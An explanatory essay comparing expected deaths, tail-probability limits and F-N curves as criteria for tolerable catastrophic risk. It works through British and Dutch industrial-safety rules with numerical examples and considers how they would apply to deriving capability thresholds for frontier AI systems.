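# Expected deaths, tail probabilities and F-N curves as criteria for tolerable catastrophic AI risk

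## What is a capability limit derived from tolerable harm?

A capability limit is a level of ability at which the developer of an AI system must add safeguards or stop. It is meant to keep such systems from contributing to deaths on a large scale, such as by helping a terrorist group obtain a biological weapon. Developers can pick the level by judgement or derive it from the amount of harm a society says it would tolerate. In the second case, analysts calculate how capable a system can become before the harm exceeds that amount. Regulators of nuclear plants, aircraft, chemical works and dikes have set numerical limits on tolerable harm for decades, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

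Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, set out this approach for the most capable general-purpose systems. They distinguish risk thresholds from capability thresholds. A risk threshold is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that society tolerates. One of their examples is a rule that the likelihood of criminals using a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. A capability threshold is a level of AI capability, such as the ability to give usable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon, at which extra safeguards or a halt become mandatory. In 2023 OpenAI called its limits "risk thresholds", but Koessler and colleagues count them as capability thresholds because they described what a model could do and contained no likelihood of harm. Lawmakers also use compute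 thresholds, which are based on the number of calculations used to train a model; the EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations. Compute is easy to measure but only loosely related to harm, and Koessler and colleagues would use it to pick out models for closer scrutiny and some early precautions.

An evaluator can measure capability by counting how many of a set of tasks a model completes. Testing the model alone cannot show how many people will die, because that also depends on how many malicious actors there are, how skilled they are, whether they can access the model and how well society has prepared. A risk threshold is therefore closer than a capability threshold to what people care about, but harder to check. Current company policies rely on capability, often using phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) criticises for lacking the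 numbers needed for consistent enforcement.

### Working backward from harm to capability

Koessler and colleagues' backward derivation starts with a risk threshold. Analysts then build a risk model, which maps the paths from a capability to harm, and use it to look for the capability at which risk would cross the threshold. That capability becomes the capability threshold.

Suppose a government will tolerate an average of one additional death a year from one kind of AI-assisted attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) splits each scenario into how often somebody starts the sequence of events, the probability that the sequence runs to its end, and the harm that follows. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply much the same quantities (attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success) and subtract the harm that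 would have occurred without AI. If ten groups try each year, none would succeed without AI, and a success kills 1,000 people, the average reaches one death a year when each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success (10 × 0.0001 × 1,000 = 1).

Analysts then find the capability at which a model's help raises the attackers' chance of success to that level. They might express this capability as a score on a test of laboratory knowledge, if they know what chance of success each score corresponds to. The same calculation can account for safeguards. If safeguards stop nine out of ten attempts, the chance of success can rise to 1 in 1,000 before the average number of deaths exceeds one, so the developer may move to a more capable model with the safeguards in place.

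Most of the difficulty lies in the risk model. Koessler and colleagues point out that there are few past incidents to learn from, that researchers poorly understand why AI systems fail, and that companies know the AI models while governments hold the intelligence about attackers. Anterola and colleagues produced a calculation for cyberattacks, but they chose the attack volumes and success probabilities themselves as illustrations. They judged the evidence on biological attacks too thin to support a number.

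Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds without determining them. They would let a company keep a capability threshold that allows too much estimated risk if the capability brings large benefits or the company has good reason to distrust the estimate. Companies could often invoke the second exception, since almost any estimate in this field gives grounds for distrust.

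Deriving capability limits from tolerable harm still has uses. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies setting capability thresholds seemed to consider mostly whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and seldom how likely that harm was. A limit based on possibility alone can be too strict. Measuring harm in deaths also lets a regulator hold cyber and biological risks to the same level. And a company that sets its tolerable level of harm in advance will find it harder to decide afterwards that whatever it measured was fine. But an interested party may still be tempted to bias the risk estimate downward. One remedy in the paper is to have different assessors estimate different steps toward the harm, such as acquiring a biological weapon and releasing it.

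The first step of the derivation can use more than one kind of number. The invented example limited an average, but Koessler and colleagues allow a risk threshold to be either a single pair of likelihood and severity, such as an expected value, or several pairs. They note that regulators who limit deaths mostly seem to use several. Anterola and colleagues use expected harm as the basic quantity for misuse and cite the 2024 paper as recommending it. This overstates the paper, which presents the expected number of fatalities as one of several possible common units.

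### Three measures of the same harm

A hazard that can kill 10, 1,000 or a million people, with the frequencies below, is enough to show how the candidate criteria differ.

| Deaths in the event (N) | Frequency per year | Frequency × deaths | Frequency of N or more deaths (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻² (once in 100 years) | 0.1 | 1.0101 × 10⁻² |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ (once in 10,000 years) | 0.1 | 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ |
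| 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁶ (once in a million years) | 1.0 | 1.00 × 10⁻⁶ |

*Expected deaths* are each possible event's yearly frequency multiplied by the deaths it would cause, summed over all events. British regulators call this potential loss of life (PLL). *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) for sites with major accident hazards, also calls it the "expectation value". Here the sum is 0.1 + 0.1 + 1.0, or 1.2 deaths a year. Yet nobody dies in about 99 years out of 100, and five-sixths of the total comes from an event that happens once in a million years.

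A *tail-probability criterion* limits the yearly probability of an event that kills at least K people, where K is the casualty level. With K at 1,000, only the two larger events count, and their combined probability is 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ per year, or about once in 9,900 years. The million-death event accounts for most of the expected deaths but only about a hundredth of that probability. The result also depends heavily on K. Raising K to 10,000 lowers it to 10⁻⁶ for the same hazard.

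An *F-N curve* shows the yearly frequency F of events that kill N or more people, for every N, so nobody has to pick a single casualty level. F is calculated by adding up the events' frequencies, from the largest event to the smallest, as in the last column of the table. Only one event kills a million or more people, so F there is 10⁻⁶. At 1,000 deaths, adding the frequency of the middle event gives 1.01 × 10⁻⁴, and at 10 deaths all three frequencies add up to 1.0101 × 10⁻². *Risk Curve*, a chapter of an engineering textbook from the Dutch university TU Delft, builds a curve the same way from two accidents, one with 10 deaths and a yearly probability of 10⁻² and one with 100 deaths and a yearly probability of 10⁻³.

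### How to read an F-N diagram

Both axes of the diagram are logarithmic, so equal steps along an axis each multiply the quantity by ten. On a linear axis one metre long that ran from zero to a million deaths, the 1,000-death event would sit one millimetre from zero and the 10-death event a hundredth of a millimetre from zero.

The curve's height at each number of deaths on the horizontal axis is the frequency of events that cause *that many deaths or more*, so the curve can fall or stay level from left to right but never rise. In the example it is a staircase. It stays flat at 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ between 11 and 1,000 deaths, because the hazard has no events of intermediate size, and drops to 10⁻⁶ just beyond 1,000.

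On linear axes, the area under the curve equals expected deaths, as TU Delft notes, and calculating it for the example again gives 1.2. On logarithmic axes, readers cannot judge expected deaths by eye, because the interval from 1,000 to a million deaths looks 1.5 times as wide as the interval from 10 to 1,000 but is about a thousand times as wide.

A regulator turns the diagram into a criterion by drawing an F-N line that the curve should not cross. The usual formula, explained in TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, is F = C/N^a. The constant C, the allowed frequency of events with one or more deaths, sets the line's height, and the exponent a sets its steepness. With a = 1, accidents with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer, and the line is conventionally called risk-neutral. With a = 2, they must be a hundred times rarer, and the line is called risk-averse. Engineers usually justify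 the steeper line by large-event aversion, the view that a thousand deaths in one explosion are worse than a thousand deaths in separate traffic accidents. Dutch authorities use a = 2 for industrial sites.

The three-event hazard passes the F-N line with C = 2 and a = 1 but fails the one with C = 2 and a = 2. With a = 1, the line allows a frequency of 0.2 a year at 10 deaths, 2 × 10⁻³ at 1,000 and 2 × 10⁻⁶ at a million. The hazard's curve stays below this line everywhere, by a factor of two at the closest point. With a = 2, the limits are 0.02, 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 2 × 10⁻¹². The hazard is still within the limit at 10 deaths, but it exceeds the limit about fiftyfold at 1,000 deaths and 500,000-fold at a million, and exceeding the line at any one point is enough to fail. An F-N line is in effect a tail-probability criterion at every casualty level at once, whereas a limit on expected deaths lets a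 low frequency at one size make up for a high frequency at another.

### Per year, per system, per person

F is a frequency, the average number of events in a year, so unlike a probability it can exceed one. If events occur independently, a frequency F corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^(−F) of at least one event in a year. Both lines above have a frequency of 2 a year at a single death, which corresponds to a probability of 86%. For rare events the two measures are nearly equal, and at 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ they agree to within a hundredth of one per cent. Writers on catastrophic risk can therefore use the words almost interchangeably, provided that the period is short. Over a century, the same annual frequency gives a probability of about 1%.

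Every limit also needs a denominator. US aviation rules allow a probability of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe landing, and nuclear regulators count per reactor-year. A limit per aircraft or per reactor doesn't cap the total risk, which grows with the number in operation. The same would hold for AI. If a regulator allowed each of twenty systems in use a yearly probability of 10⁻⁴ of causing a mass-casualty event, the country would face a yearly probability of about 2 × 10⁻³. TU Delft describes a Dutch proposal for flood defence that avoids this by first setting a tolerable total for the nation and then dividing it among the sites.

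The limit's scope also matters. The US aerospace industry once had a separate limit of 30 × 10⁻⁶ for each of three dangers in a rocket launch (flying debris, toxic release and blast), and later replaced them with a single combined limit of 10⁻⁴, which is roughly the same total. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest that a period of twelve months might suit the business cycle, but they warn that a biological weapon may take several years to develop and would then fall outside it. Where AI adds to an existing danger, they would count only the absolute increase, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from sharks. They leave open whether the baseline should include competitors' models, which would let each company excuse its own recklessness by pointing to that of the others.

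The last distinction is between individual and societal risk. Individual risk is the yearly probability that a particular person dies from the hazard. Societal risk, as HSE defines it, is the relationship between the frequency of an event and the number of people affected. TU Delft gives the example of a car that has a 10⁻⁵ chance per year of killing someone through a technical failure. Expected deaths are 0.01 a year with 1,000 such cars on the road and 100 a year with 10 million, although the risk to each driver is the same.

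Many regulators use the same limit for individual risk, 10⁻⁶ a year, but they disagree widely on societal risk. A survey that Koessler and colleagues cite found acceptable frequencies for 1,000 deaths ranging from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ a year. The individual limit gives almost no protection against catastrophes. The 1.2 expected deaths in the example, spread over about eight billion people, come to 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per person, thousands of times below the limit. Even an event with a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing everyone on Earth would only just reach it. This is why all three criteria above measure harm across the population.

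In the first step of the derivation, a society must still choose whether to limit expected deaths, tail probabilities or the F-N curve. In a pandemic-scale hazard, most deaths may come from very rare, very large events. Which measure should the society limit in that case, and how much would the capability threshold change if it chose another?

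## How do Britain and the Netherlands limit accidents that kill many people?

Britain and the Netherlands both use a line on an F-N diagram to limit how often an industrial site may have an accident that kills many people. The British line has a slope exponent of 1 and the Dutch line has an exponent of 2, so the two limits differ most for the largest accidents. Regulators in both countries based their limits on risks that people already lived with. Officials have had some freedom to accept sites that exceed the limits.

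### Canvey Island and the British limit

In Britain, HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) proposes treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. The limit applies to a single industrial activity, such as a chemical complex under one company's control, a cross-country pipeline, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. It is a tail-probability criterion with a casualty level of 50.

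The frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year goes back to HSE's study of whether industrial installations on Canvey Island, on the Thames, could cause a major accident among the people living nearby. According to HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), the study led to safety improvements that cut the calculated chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties to about that level. Parliament discussed the findings, and ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. They made this judgment about a working industrial area, without a general theory of how many deaths a society should accept.

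The Canvey result was in casualties, which usually include the injured, so it still had to be converted into deaths. In 1991 a committee advising the Health and Safety Commission, the body above HSE, used Canvey to judge the transport of dangerous goods by road, rail and sea. It set the limit of tolerability for a local community at 500 deaths with a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. It then drew a line through that point with a slope of −1 on the logarithmic diagram, or a slope exponent a of 1, which gives F = 0.1/N.

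Ten years later HSE kept the frequency but lowered the number of deaths to 50, which made the limit ten times stricter. In the passage that sets the new limit, HSE credits Canvey and the committee but does not explain the change. The reason may be that HSE aimed the 2001 limit particularly at hazards that people have some choice about accepting. It had written in 1992 that society might reasonably demand a lower risk in such cases.

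The 2001 limit is a single point, which HSE extended into a line, again with a slope of −1, in its withdrawn guide for inspectors. Since 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01, the line is F = 10⁻²/N. It allows accidents with 10 or more deaths once in 1,000 years and those with 1,000 or more once in 100,000 years.

Besides Canvey, HSE considered the Thames Barrier, whose specification required the chance of a freak tide overtopping it to stay below 1 in 1,000 a year. The predicted chance of an aircraft crash killing 500 or more people in Britain was also 1 in 1,000 a year. From these "rough comparisons" HSE inferred that people will tolerate at most a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a major disaster they can do little to avoid, and would like it to be below 1 in 5,000. It judged a nuclear accident to be of comparable gravity if it would eventually kill between 100 and 1,000 people. HSE calculated that a programme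 of 20 to 50 modern reactors had about the same chance of killing some hundreds of people as the installations at Canvey.

Economists call this reasoning revealed preference, because it treats what a society puts up with as evidence of what it finds tolerable. The method gives a regulator a defensible starting number, but people may put up with a risk because they don't know about it or cannot move away. The number also depends on the kind of hazard it came from. HSE warns that its criteria apply directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. An AI-assisted pandemic is even less like an accident at Canvey Island than those are, so applying the British line to it requires a separate argument.

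### The duty to go below the limit

A British operator whose site meets the limit still has to reduce the risk further where it reasonably can. HSE first set out this system in 1988, after Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended published guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE calls a risk "acceptable" when people are prepared to take it more or less as it is, and "tolerable" when they live with it to get some benefit, trust that somebody is controlling it, and expect them to reduce it further where possible.

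HSE therefore divides risk into three bands. In the top band, the risk is intolerable, and the operator must reduce it almost regardless of cost. In the middle band, the operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). In the bottom band, the risk is "broadly acceptable", and good practice is normally enough. For a member of the public, HSE puts the upper boundary at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year and the lower one at 1 in a million. For accidents that kill many people, the withdrawn guide assumed a lower boundary a hundred times below the upper one, which gives the line F = 10⁻⁴/N.

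The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal held that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if that burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. HSE has no formula for when a disproportion becomes gross, but it expects operators to spend more per unit of risk reduction when the risk is high. It does not consider whether a particular company can afford the precaution.

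In the withdrawn guide, HSE valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 prices and mentioned a suggestion that costs might have to reach ten times the benefits before an operator could refuse a safety measure. As a rough example, suppose a new valve would lower a site's expected deaths by 0.01 a year for 30 years, preventing 0.3 deaths, a benefit worth about £500,000. If the site were near the top of the middle band, its operator would have to fit the valve unless it cost more than about £5 million. Near the bottom of the band, where the ratio could be close to one, a cost of £600,000 might justify leaving it out.

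The British line has a slope of −1, which gives no extra weight to large accidents. However, HSE wants the judgement of what is grossly disproportionate to reflect the possibility of many people dying at once, because it believes society is more averse to one accident that kills 10 people than to ten accidents that kill one each. An operator might therefore have to pay more to prevent a large accident than to prevent the same number of deaths in small ones. HSE's specialists later came to prefer expected deaths as the measure.

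### How firmly Britain applies its limit

HSE called risks above the 2001 point intolerable, but its withdrawn guide described a policy of not forcing operators to reduce risks that were purely societal, meaning that many people might die together although no one person faced a high risk. The guide called the region above the line "uncomfortably high". Operators were to adopt cheap measures voluntarily, and larger reductions could wait until a plant reached the end of its life.

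*Recent Developments in the Use of Societal Risk Assessment for Land Use* (O'Donnell, 2009) put about 50 of the roughly 1,400 sites covered by Britain's major-accident regulations (COMAH) above the limit, or between 3% and 4%. O'Donnell, who worked at HSE, describes the criterion as an accident that could "harm" 50 or more people, whereas the 2001 limit counts only deaths, so the number of sites over the limit may have been smaller. Britain still knew of dozens of sites that its own estimates put at or beyond the edge of tolerability, and it sought gradual improvements.

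Britain can more easily be strict about housing near a chemical site before anyone moves in, because refusing permission for an unbuilt house costs much less than altering a working factory. When a local authority asks about new housing near such a site, HSE advises against significant developments where the individual risk exceeds 10 in a million a year, and raises no safety objection below 1 in a million. In between, it considers the size of the development and who would live there.

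However, individual risk can be low even where an accident would kill many people. HSE gives the example of a supermarket close to a hazardous site. Each shopper spends so little time there that their personal risk is trivial, but the shop is always full. HSE's planning rules therefore treated 100 shoppers at peak times as equivalent to ten houses. But HSE assessed each development separately, and O'Donnell notes that its advice on a new one took no account of how many people already lived nearby. A series of permissions could therefore raise the possible death toll of an accident even though each looked harmless when HSE assessed it.

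Britain still has an official point at 50 deaths, published in 2001, but HSE has withdrawn the inspectors' guide that extended it into a line. HSE has also withdrawn a companion note, *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, guidance for assessors last updated in February 2024, still cites the 2001 document as an example of published criteria for deciding whether a risk is broadly acceptable. It also refers assessors to the withdrawn guide for details.

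### The Dutch line

The Dutch limit for an industrial installation is F = 10⁻³/N² a year. *New Safety Standards for Coastal Flood Defences in the Netherlands* (Jonkman, Jongejan and colleagues, 2010) traces it to filling stations that sell liquefied petroleum gas. Dutch authorities later extended it to every site covered by the Seveso directive, the European law on major chemical hazards. They kept the same formula, although the same reduction in risk may cost far more at some kinds of site than at others.

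| Deaths (N) | British line, 10⁻²/N | Dutch line, 10⁻³/N² | Dutch line stricter by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻³ (once in 1,000 years) | 10⁻⁵ (once in 100,000 years) | 100 times |
| 50 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ (once in 5,000 years) | 4 × 10⁻⁷ (once in 2.5 million years) | 500 times |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁵ (once in 100,000 years) | 10⁻⁹ (once in a billion years) | 10,000 times |

The ratio between the British and Dutch lines is 10 × N, so it grows with the number of deaths, N. The lines differ by a factor of 10 at one death and by a factor of 500 at 50 deaths. The additional factor of 50 comes from their different slopes.

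This comparison somewhat exaggerates the practical difference, because a British site just below its line must still meet the ALARP duty. But the lower British boundary, F = 10⁻⁴/N, is also above the Dutch line for any accident with more than 10 deaths. A site with a 1 in 20 million yearly chance of killing 1,000 people would have been broadly acceptable under the British guide, but its risk would be 50 times the level set by the Dutch line.

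A Dutch site whose risk exceeded the F-N line did not automatically lose its permit. According to TU Delft, the line serves as a reference value, and the authority may accept a risk above or below it but must justify the decision either way. The limit on individual risk is much firmer. It gained legal status in 2004, and Jonkman and colleagues report that authorities refused permits if homes or other vulnerable buildings would be in areas where the yearly risk of death exceeded 1 in a million. In both countries, then, regulators have been more willing to compel operators to act over the risk to one neighbour than over the risk of many people dying together.

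These accounts describe the rules before the Dutch Environment and Planning Act took effect in 2024. TU Delft's textbook presents the line as current but does not mention the Act, so it does not establish whether authorities in 2026 must still justify exceeding the line.

The Dutch experience also shows that applying a numerical limit depends heavily on the model used to calculate the risk. Jonkman and colleagues note that the calculated position of a risk contour could vary by orders of magnitude with the engineer's judgement and choice of model. Because permits depended on the result, the government prescribed a single model that left analysts little room for interpretation. This made decisions consistent but ignored some of what engineers knew about particular sites. A capability limit derived from tolerable harm would have the same problem to a greater degree, because there is no agreed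 model of AI-assisted attacks. Two analysts using the same F-N line could disagree about the capability threshold by more than the factor of 500 between the British and Dutch limits at 50 deaths.

### From a national limit to a single site

The Dutch flood-defence proposal that starts from a national total came from the Technical Advisory Committee on Water Defences. As TU Delft explains, the committee proposed the criterion

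E + kσ ≤ 100β

where E is the expected number of deaths a year across the country and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how far the yearly toll varies around that average. The committee set k, its index of risk aversion, at 3. The policy factor β depends on how voluntary the activity is and how much the people exposed benefit from it. It is 100 for mountain climbing, 1 for driving a car, 0.1 for living with floods and 0.01 for living near a factory.

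Adding the standard deviation penalises large accidents. If an accident with yearly probability p kills exactly N people, the expected number of deaths E is pN and the standard deviation σ is N√(p(1 − p)). A 1 in 100 chance of one death and a 1 in 10,000 chance of 100 deaths both give an E of 0.01 a year. But σ is about 0.1 for the single death and about 1.0 for the hundred. E + 3σ is therefore 0.31 for the first and 3.01 for the second, so the rarer, larger accident is almost ten times worse by this criterion.

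TU Delft's textbook chapter has misprints in this example. The 2024 edition gives σ as 0.1 for the accident with 100 deaths, because its variance formula multiplies by N instead of N². With that value, the two accidents would look almost equally bad, and the example would no longer show risk aversion. A newer edition gives roughly the right σ for the large accident but prints 0.0099 instead of 0.0995 for the small one.

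The national criterion leads to a limit for each site in a few steps. Take 1,000 independent sites, each with a small yearly probability p of an accident that kills N people. The variances of independent sites add up, so the national standard deviation is √1,000 times that of one site, or about N√(1,000p). For rare accidents E is small enough to ignore. At 10 deaths on the resulting line, it is only about 3% of 3σ. That leaves

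3N√(1,000p) ≤ 100β

and therefore

p ≤ (100β / (3√1,000))² / N².

With β = 0.03, the bracket is 3/94.9, or 0.0316. Its square is 10⁻³, which gives the Dutch line of 10⁻³/N².

The steep slope can come from limiting the standard deviation, which grows in proportion to N but only to the square root of p. A fixed limit on it therefore gives a slope exponent of 2. The aversion index k affects only the height of the line. Lowering k from 3 to 1 would multiply the allowed frequency by nine at every size of accident.

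The calculation is weaker as a justification for the Dutch number. The committee's own table assigns a factory a β of 0.01, and with that value the constant would be about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, nine times stricter than the actual line. TU Delft says only that the two requirements correspond if β is 0.03. The value of 0.03 looks chosen to reproduce a line that regulators had already drawn for filling stations. The calculation does show that the line is compatible with a national limit of a particular size.

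Britain has no comparable national limit. The 1991 transport committee tried to find one by multiplying the risk per tonne of dangerous goods at Canvey by the tonnage handled nationwide, but HSE records that the committee could not decide whether risks above the result were intolerable. The lack of a national limit matters when there are many sites, because their risks add up. If all 1,400 British sites in O'Donnell's count ran exactly at the limit for a single site, the country could expect an accident with 50 or more deaths about every three and a half years (1,400 × 1/5,000 = 0.28 a year). If 1,000 sites were exactly on the Dutch line, the interval would be 2,500 years. These intervals are not forecasts, because most real sites are well below their limits.

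The Dutch method assumes that accidents at different sites are independent. Flooding often violates this assumption, because one storm can break many dikes. Jonkman and colleagues note that the 1953 flood caused about 140 breaches in about ten of today's dike rings, the areas enclosed by dikes and high ground. If, in the extreme case, all 1,000 sites failed together or not at all, the national standard deviation would be 1,000 times that of one site instead of about 32 times. The constant for each site would then have to fall from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶. Products built on the same AI model could similarly share a fault, and a regulator who treated them as independent would allow each one too much risk.

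Floods also show how much tolerated risks can differ within one country. For 100 dike rings and a β of 0.1, the committee's method gives a line of 0.11/N². Jonkman and colleagues calculated how high the constant would have to be for each existing dike ring to pass. The worst was IJsselmonde, which had a yearly flood probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ and an expected 1,341 deaths in a flood. It needed a constant of 150, more than a thousand times the committee's value for floods and 150,000 times the value for a chemical site. Under the line for chemical sites, the flood risk in much of the low-lying Netherlands would have been intolerable. The estimates were preliminary, and the country has had new flood standards since 2017.

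### A line that stops at 1,000 deaths

The British and Dutch F-N lines extend to any number of deaths, so an accident of any size meets the criterion if it is rare enough. At 10,000 deaths, the British line allows a frequency of 10⁻⁶ a year and the Dutch line 10⁻¹¹. Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, ends its line at 1,000 deaths, so no accident above that size can meet its criterion, however improbable it is.

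With such a cut-off, analysts do not have to determine whether a catastrophe will happen once in a billion years or once in ten billion, which no accident record could settle. They only have to establish whether an accident at the site could kill more than 1,000 people. At a chemical plant, they can estimate this from the amount of the substance stored and the number of people it could reach, and the operator can comply by storing less. Deaths from a contagious disease cannot be bounded in this way, so the Flemish rule, applied literally, would prohibit any AI system with even the smallest chance of contributing to a pandemic.

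## Why do some risk analysts prefer a limit on expected deaths?

A site meets the British or the Dutch criterion if its F-N curve never crosses the line, regardless of how far below the line the curve stays. Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argued that this procedure can lead to unreasonable conclusions and inconsistent verdicts. They preferred to minimise expected disutility, the average harm from accidents. An analyst calculates it like expected deaths, but replaces the number of deaths in each accident with a score for how bad the accident is. If the score is the number of deaths, the two measures are equal.

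### A verdict from one point on the curve

Evans later restated the argument with Niels Peter Høj, an engineering consultant, in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (2023). For each number of deaths, they divide the frequency on the hazard's F-N curve by the frequency that the line allows. The largest of these ratios measures how intolerable the hazard is. A hazard that scores above 1 fails, and one that scores exactly 1 is just tolerable. Choosing between two designs this way means picking the one whose largest ratio is smaller, which decision theorists call a minimax rule.

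Only the largest ratio affects the decision. For the hazard with three possible events, which kill 10, 1,000 or a million people, and the line F = 2/N, the ratio is about 0.05 at both 10 and 1,000 deaths and 0.5 at a million. The hazard therefore scores 0.5 because of the million-death event alone. The two smaller events could each become about ten times as frequent without changing that score, but expected deaths would rise from 1.2 to about 3 a year.

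Two hazards can be equally tolerable under an F-N line but have very different expected deaths. Suppose the line is F = 1/n. A system that has only one kind of accident and just touches the line has exactly one expected death a year, whether the accident kills 10 people once in 10 years or 1,000 people once in 1,000 years. A second system, with accidents of every size, is also just tolerable if its curve follows the line at every whole number from 1 to 1,000. Its expected deaths equal the area under the curve, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/1,000, or about 7.5 a year. Høj gets the same factor of 7.5 in *F-N Criterion lines*, using a line a hundred times lower.

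A regulator who relied on the line would approve the second system, which has 7.5 expected deaths a year, and reject a plant that killed 100 people twice a century, which has only 2. The line allows more expected deaths when larger accidents are possible. If the curve followed the line up to a million deaths, the total would be about 14 a year, and if it continued to the world's population, about 23.

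A steeper line doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a regulator thinks the badness of an accident rises with the square of the number of deaths, and so draws the line 1/n². Any system with a single kind of accident on that line has an expected disutility of 1 a year, while a system that follows the line from 1 to 1,000 deaths has about 13. The second system is about 13 times worse by the regulator's own measure of harm, even though both just meet the limit.

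Jongejan's (2008) doctoral thesis at TU Delft, *How safe is safe enough?*, examines the same difficulty from the point of view of the official who draws the line. The official considers a plant just acceptable if it has a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing 10 people and a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 100, and draws an F-N line along that plant's curve. If the plant then eliminates the larger accident, the line still allows 0.0101 accidents a year with 10 or more deaths, so the plant may replace each accident that would have killed 100 people with one that kills 10. This trade-off is right only if the official thinks 100 deaths are no worse than 10. If every death counts equally, the smaller accident could happen 0.011 times a year, and if badness rises with the square of the deaths, 0.02 times. The correct height of the line at 10 deaths therefore depends on which other accidents can happen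 at the plant, so the official cannot fix it in advance for all plants.

### Two failures that add up to a pass

Evans and Verlander considered inconsistency the more serious objection. If two systems are both tolerable, both intolerable or both exactly at their limits, the same should be true of the pair when it is judged against the sum of those limits. F-N lines can break this rule. In the counterexample from Evans and Høj, one system has 0.1 accidents a year that kill 10 people and the other has 0.01 a year that kill 100. The limit for each system is 1/n accidents a year that kill n or more people, so the limit for the pair is 2/n. Each system reaches its limit, but the pair stays below its own, with 0.11 accidents a year that kill 10 or more people against a limit of 0.2, and 0.01 that kill 100 or more against a limit of 0.02.

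| | First system | Second system | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly frequency of 10 or more deaths | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Limit at 10 deaths | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Yearly frequency of 100 or more deaths | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Limit at 100 deaths | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Largest ratio of frequency to limit | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Expected deaths a year | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each system alone is barely tolerable, but the pair scores only 0.55, so all the accidents could become about 80% more frequent before the pair reached its limit.

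The result is stranger if both kinds of accident become 50% more frequent, because each system then scores 1.5 and fails, while the pair scores 0.825 and passes. The first system's large unused allowance at 100 deaths covers the second system's excess there, and the second system's unused allowance at 10 deaths covers the first system's excess at 10 deaths.

Limits on expected deaths for separate systems can be added together. If the limit is one expected death a year for each system, it is two for the pair, and the original pair causes exactly two. After the 50% increase, each system causes 1.5 and the pair causes 3, so the systems exceed their limits both separately and together. This holds even if the two systems tend to have accidents at the same time, because the expected total is always the sum of the expected deaths from each system.

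Expected deaths is not the only consistent criterion. A tail-probability criterion with one casualty level is also consistent, because the frequencies of accidents above that level can be added. So is expected disutility, provided that the analyst adds up the disutility of separate accidents. An F-N line is inconsistent because the analyst judges each system at the casualty level where that system does worst against the line.

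That proviso matters when several activities contribute to the same accident. Suppose a gas release would kill 100 people, 50 in each of two new housing estates, and HSE weighted accidents by the square of the deaths. Assessed together, the estates would score 100², or 10,000. If the builder applied for permission for one estate at a time and HSE assessed each on its own, they would score 50² each, or 5,000 in total. O'Donnell calls this "salami slicing" and lists it as a disadvantage of measures that give extra weight to large accidents. Counting each death once removes the advantage of splitting the application, because the total is 100 either way.

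### Dividing one budget among several developers

People exposed to AI risk care about the total from all systems, and no single company controls that total. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic as acknowledging that the overall level of catastrophic risk depends on several developers. A government that wanted to cap the total would have to divide the permitted risk among them.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) describes a quantitative risk tolerance as a "budget" that developers may divide among different capabilities. To improve its model's coding, a company might allocate more of the budget to the risk of cyberattacks and less to something else. A limit on expected deaths is easy to divide this way. If a government allows two developers one expected death a year each and the first uses only 0.4, the government can give the remaining 0.6 to the second without asking whether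 the deaths would come from many small attacks or a few large ones.

The developer can also calculate how much a safeguard would reduce expected deaths. Anterola and colleagues multiply a model's expected harm by a factor that depends on how the company releases it. The factor is 1 for public access through the company's servers, less than 1 for vetted customers, and possibly more than 1 if the company publishes the model for anyone to copy and alter. Suppose a developer's limit is one expected death across all its models, and public access to one model would account for 0.8 of it. If the factor for vetted customers were 0.25, restricting access would reduce the 0.8 to 0.2, leaving another 0.6 for other models.

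With F-N lines, the result could depend on who owned the models. Suppose the two systems in the table are AI models, and the first assists attacks that kill 10 people while the second assists attacks that kill 100. After the 50% increase, two separate developers would each exceed their share and have to stop, but a company that owned both models would pass, even though the attacks and deaths would be the same. The two developers could therefore pass by merging, without making anyone safer.

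Jongejan reports that Evans and Verlander found this kind of effect for airlines, where moving activities between companies could change whether the risk was acceptable. He also describes the opposite incentive, to split up, when every company has the same limit regardless of size. A large chemical plant that exceeded the Dutch line could divide itself into smaller legal entities, each with its own full allowance. At first the limit on individual risk discouraged this, because the new entities would have endangered each other, but the Netherlands abandoned that provision in 2004.

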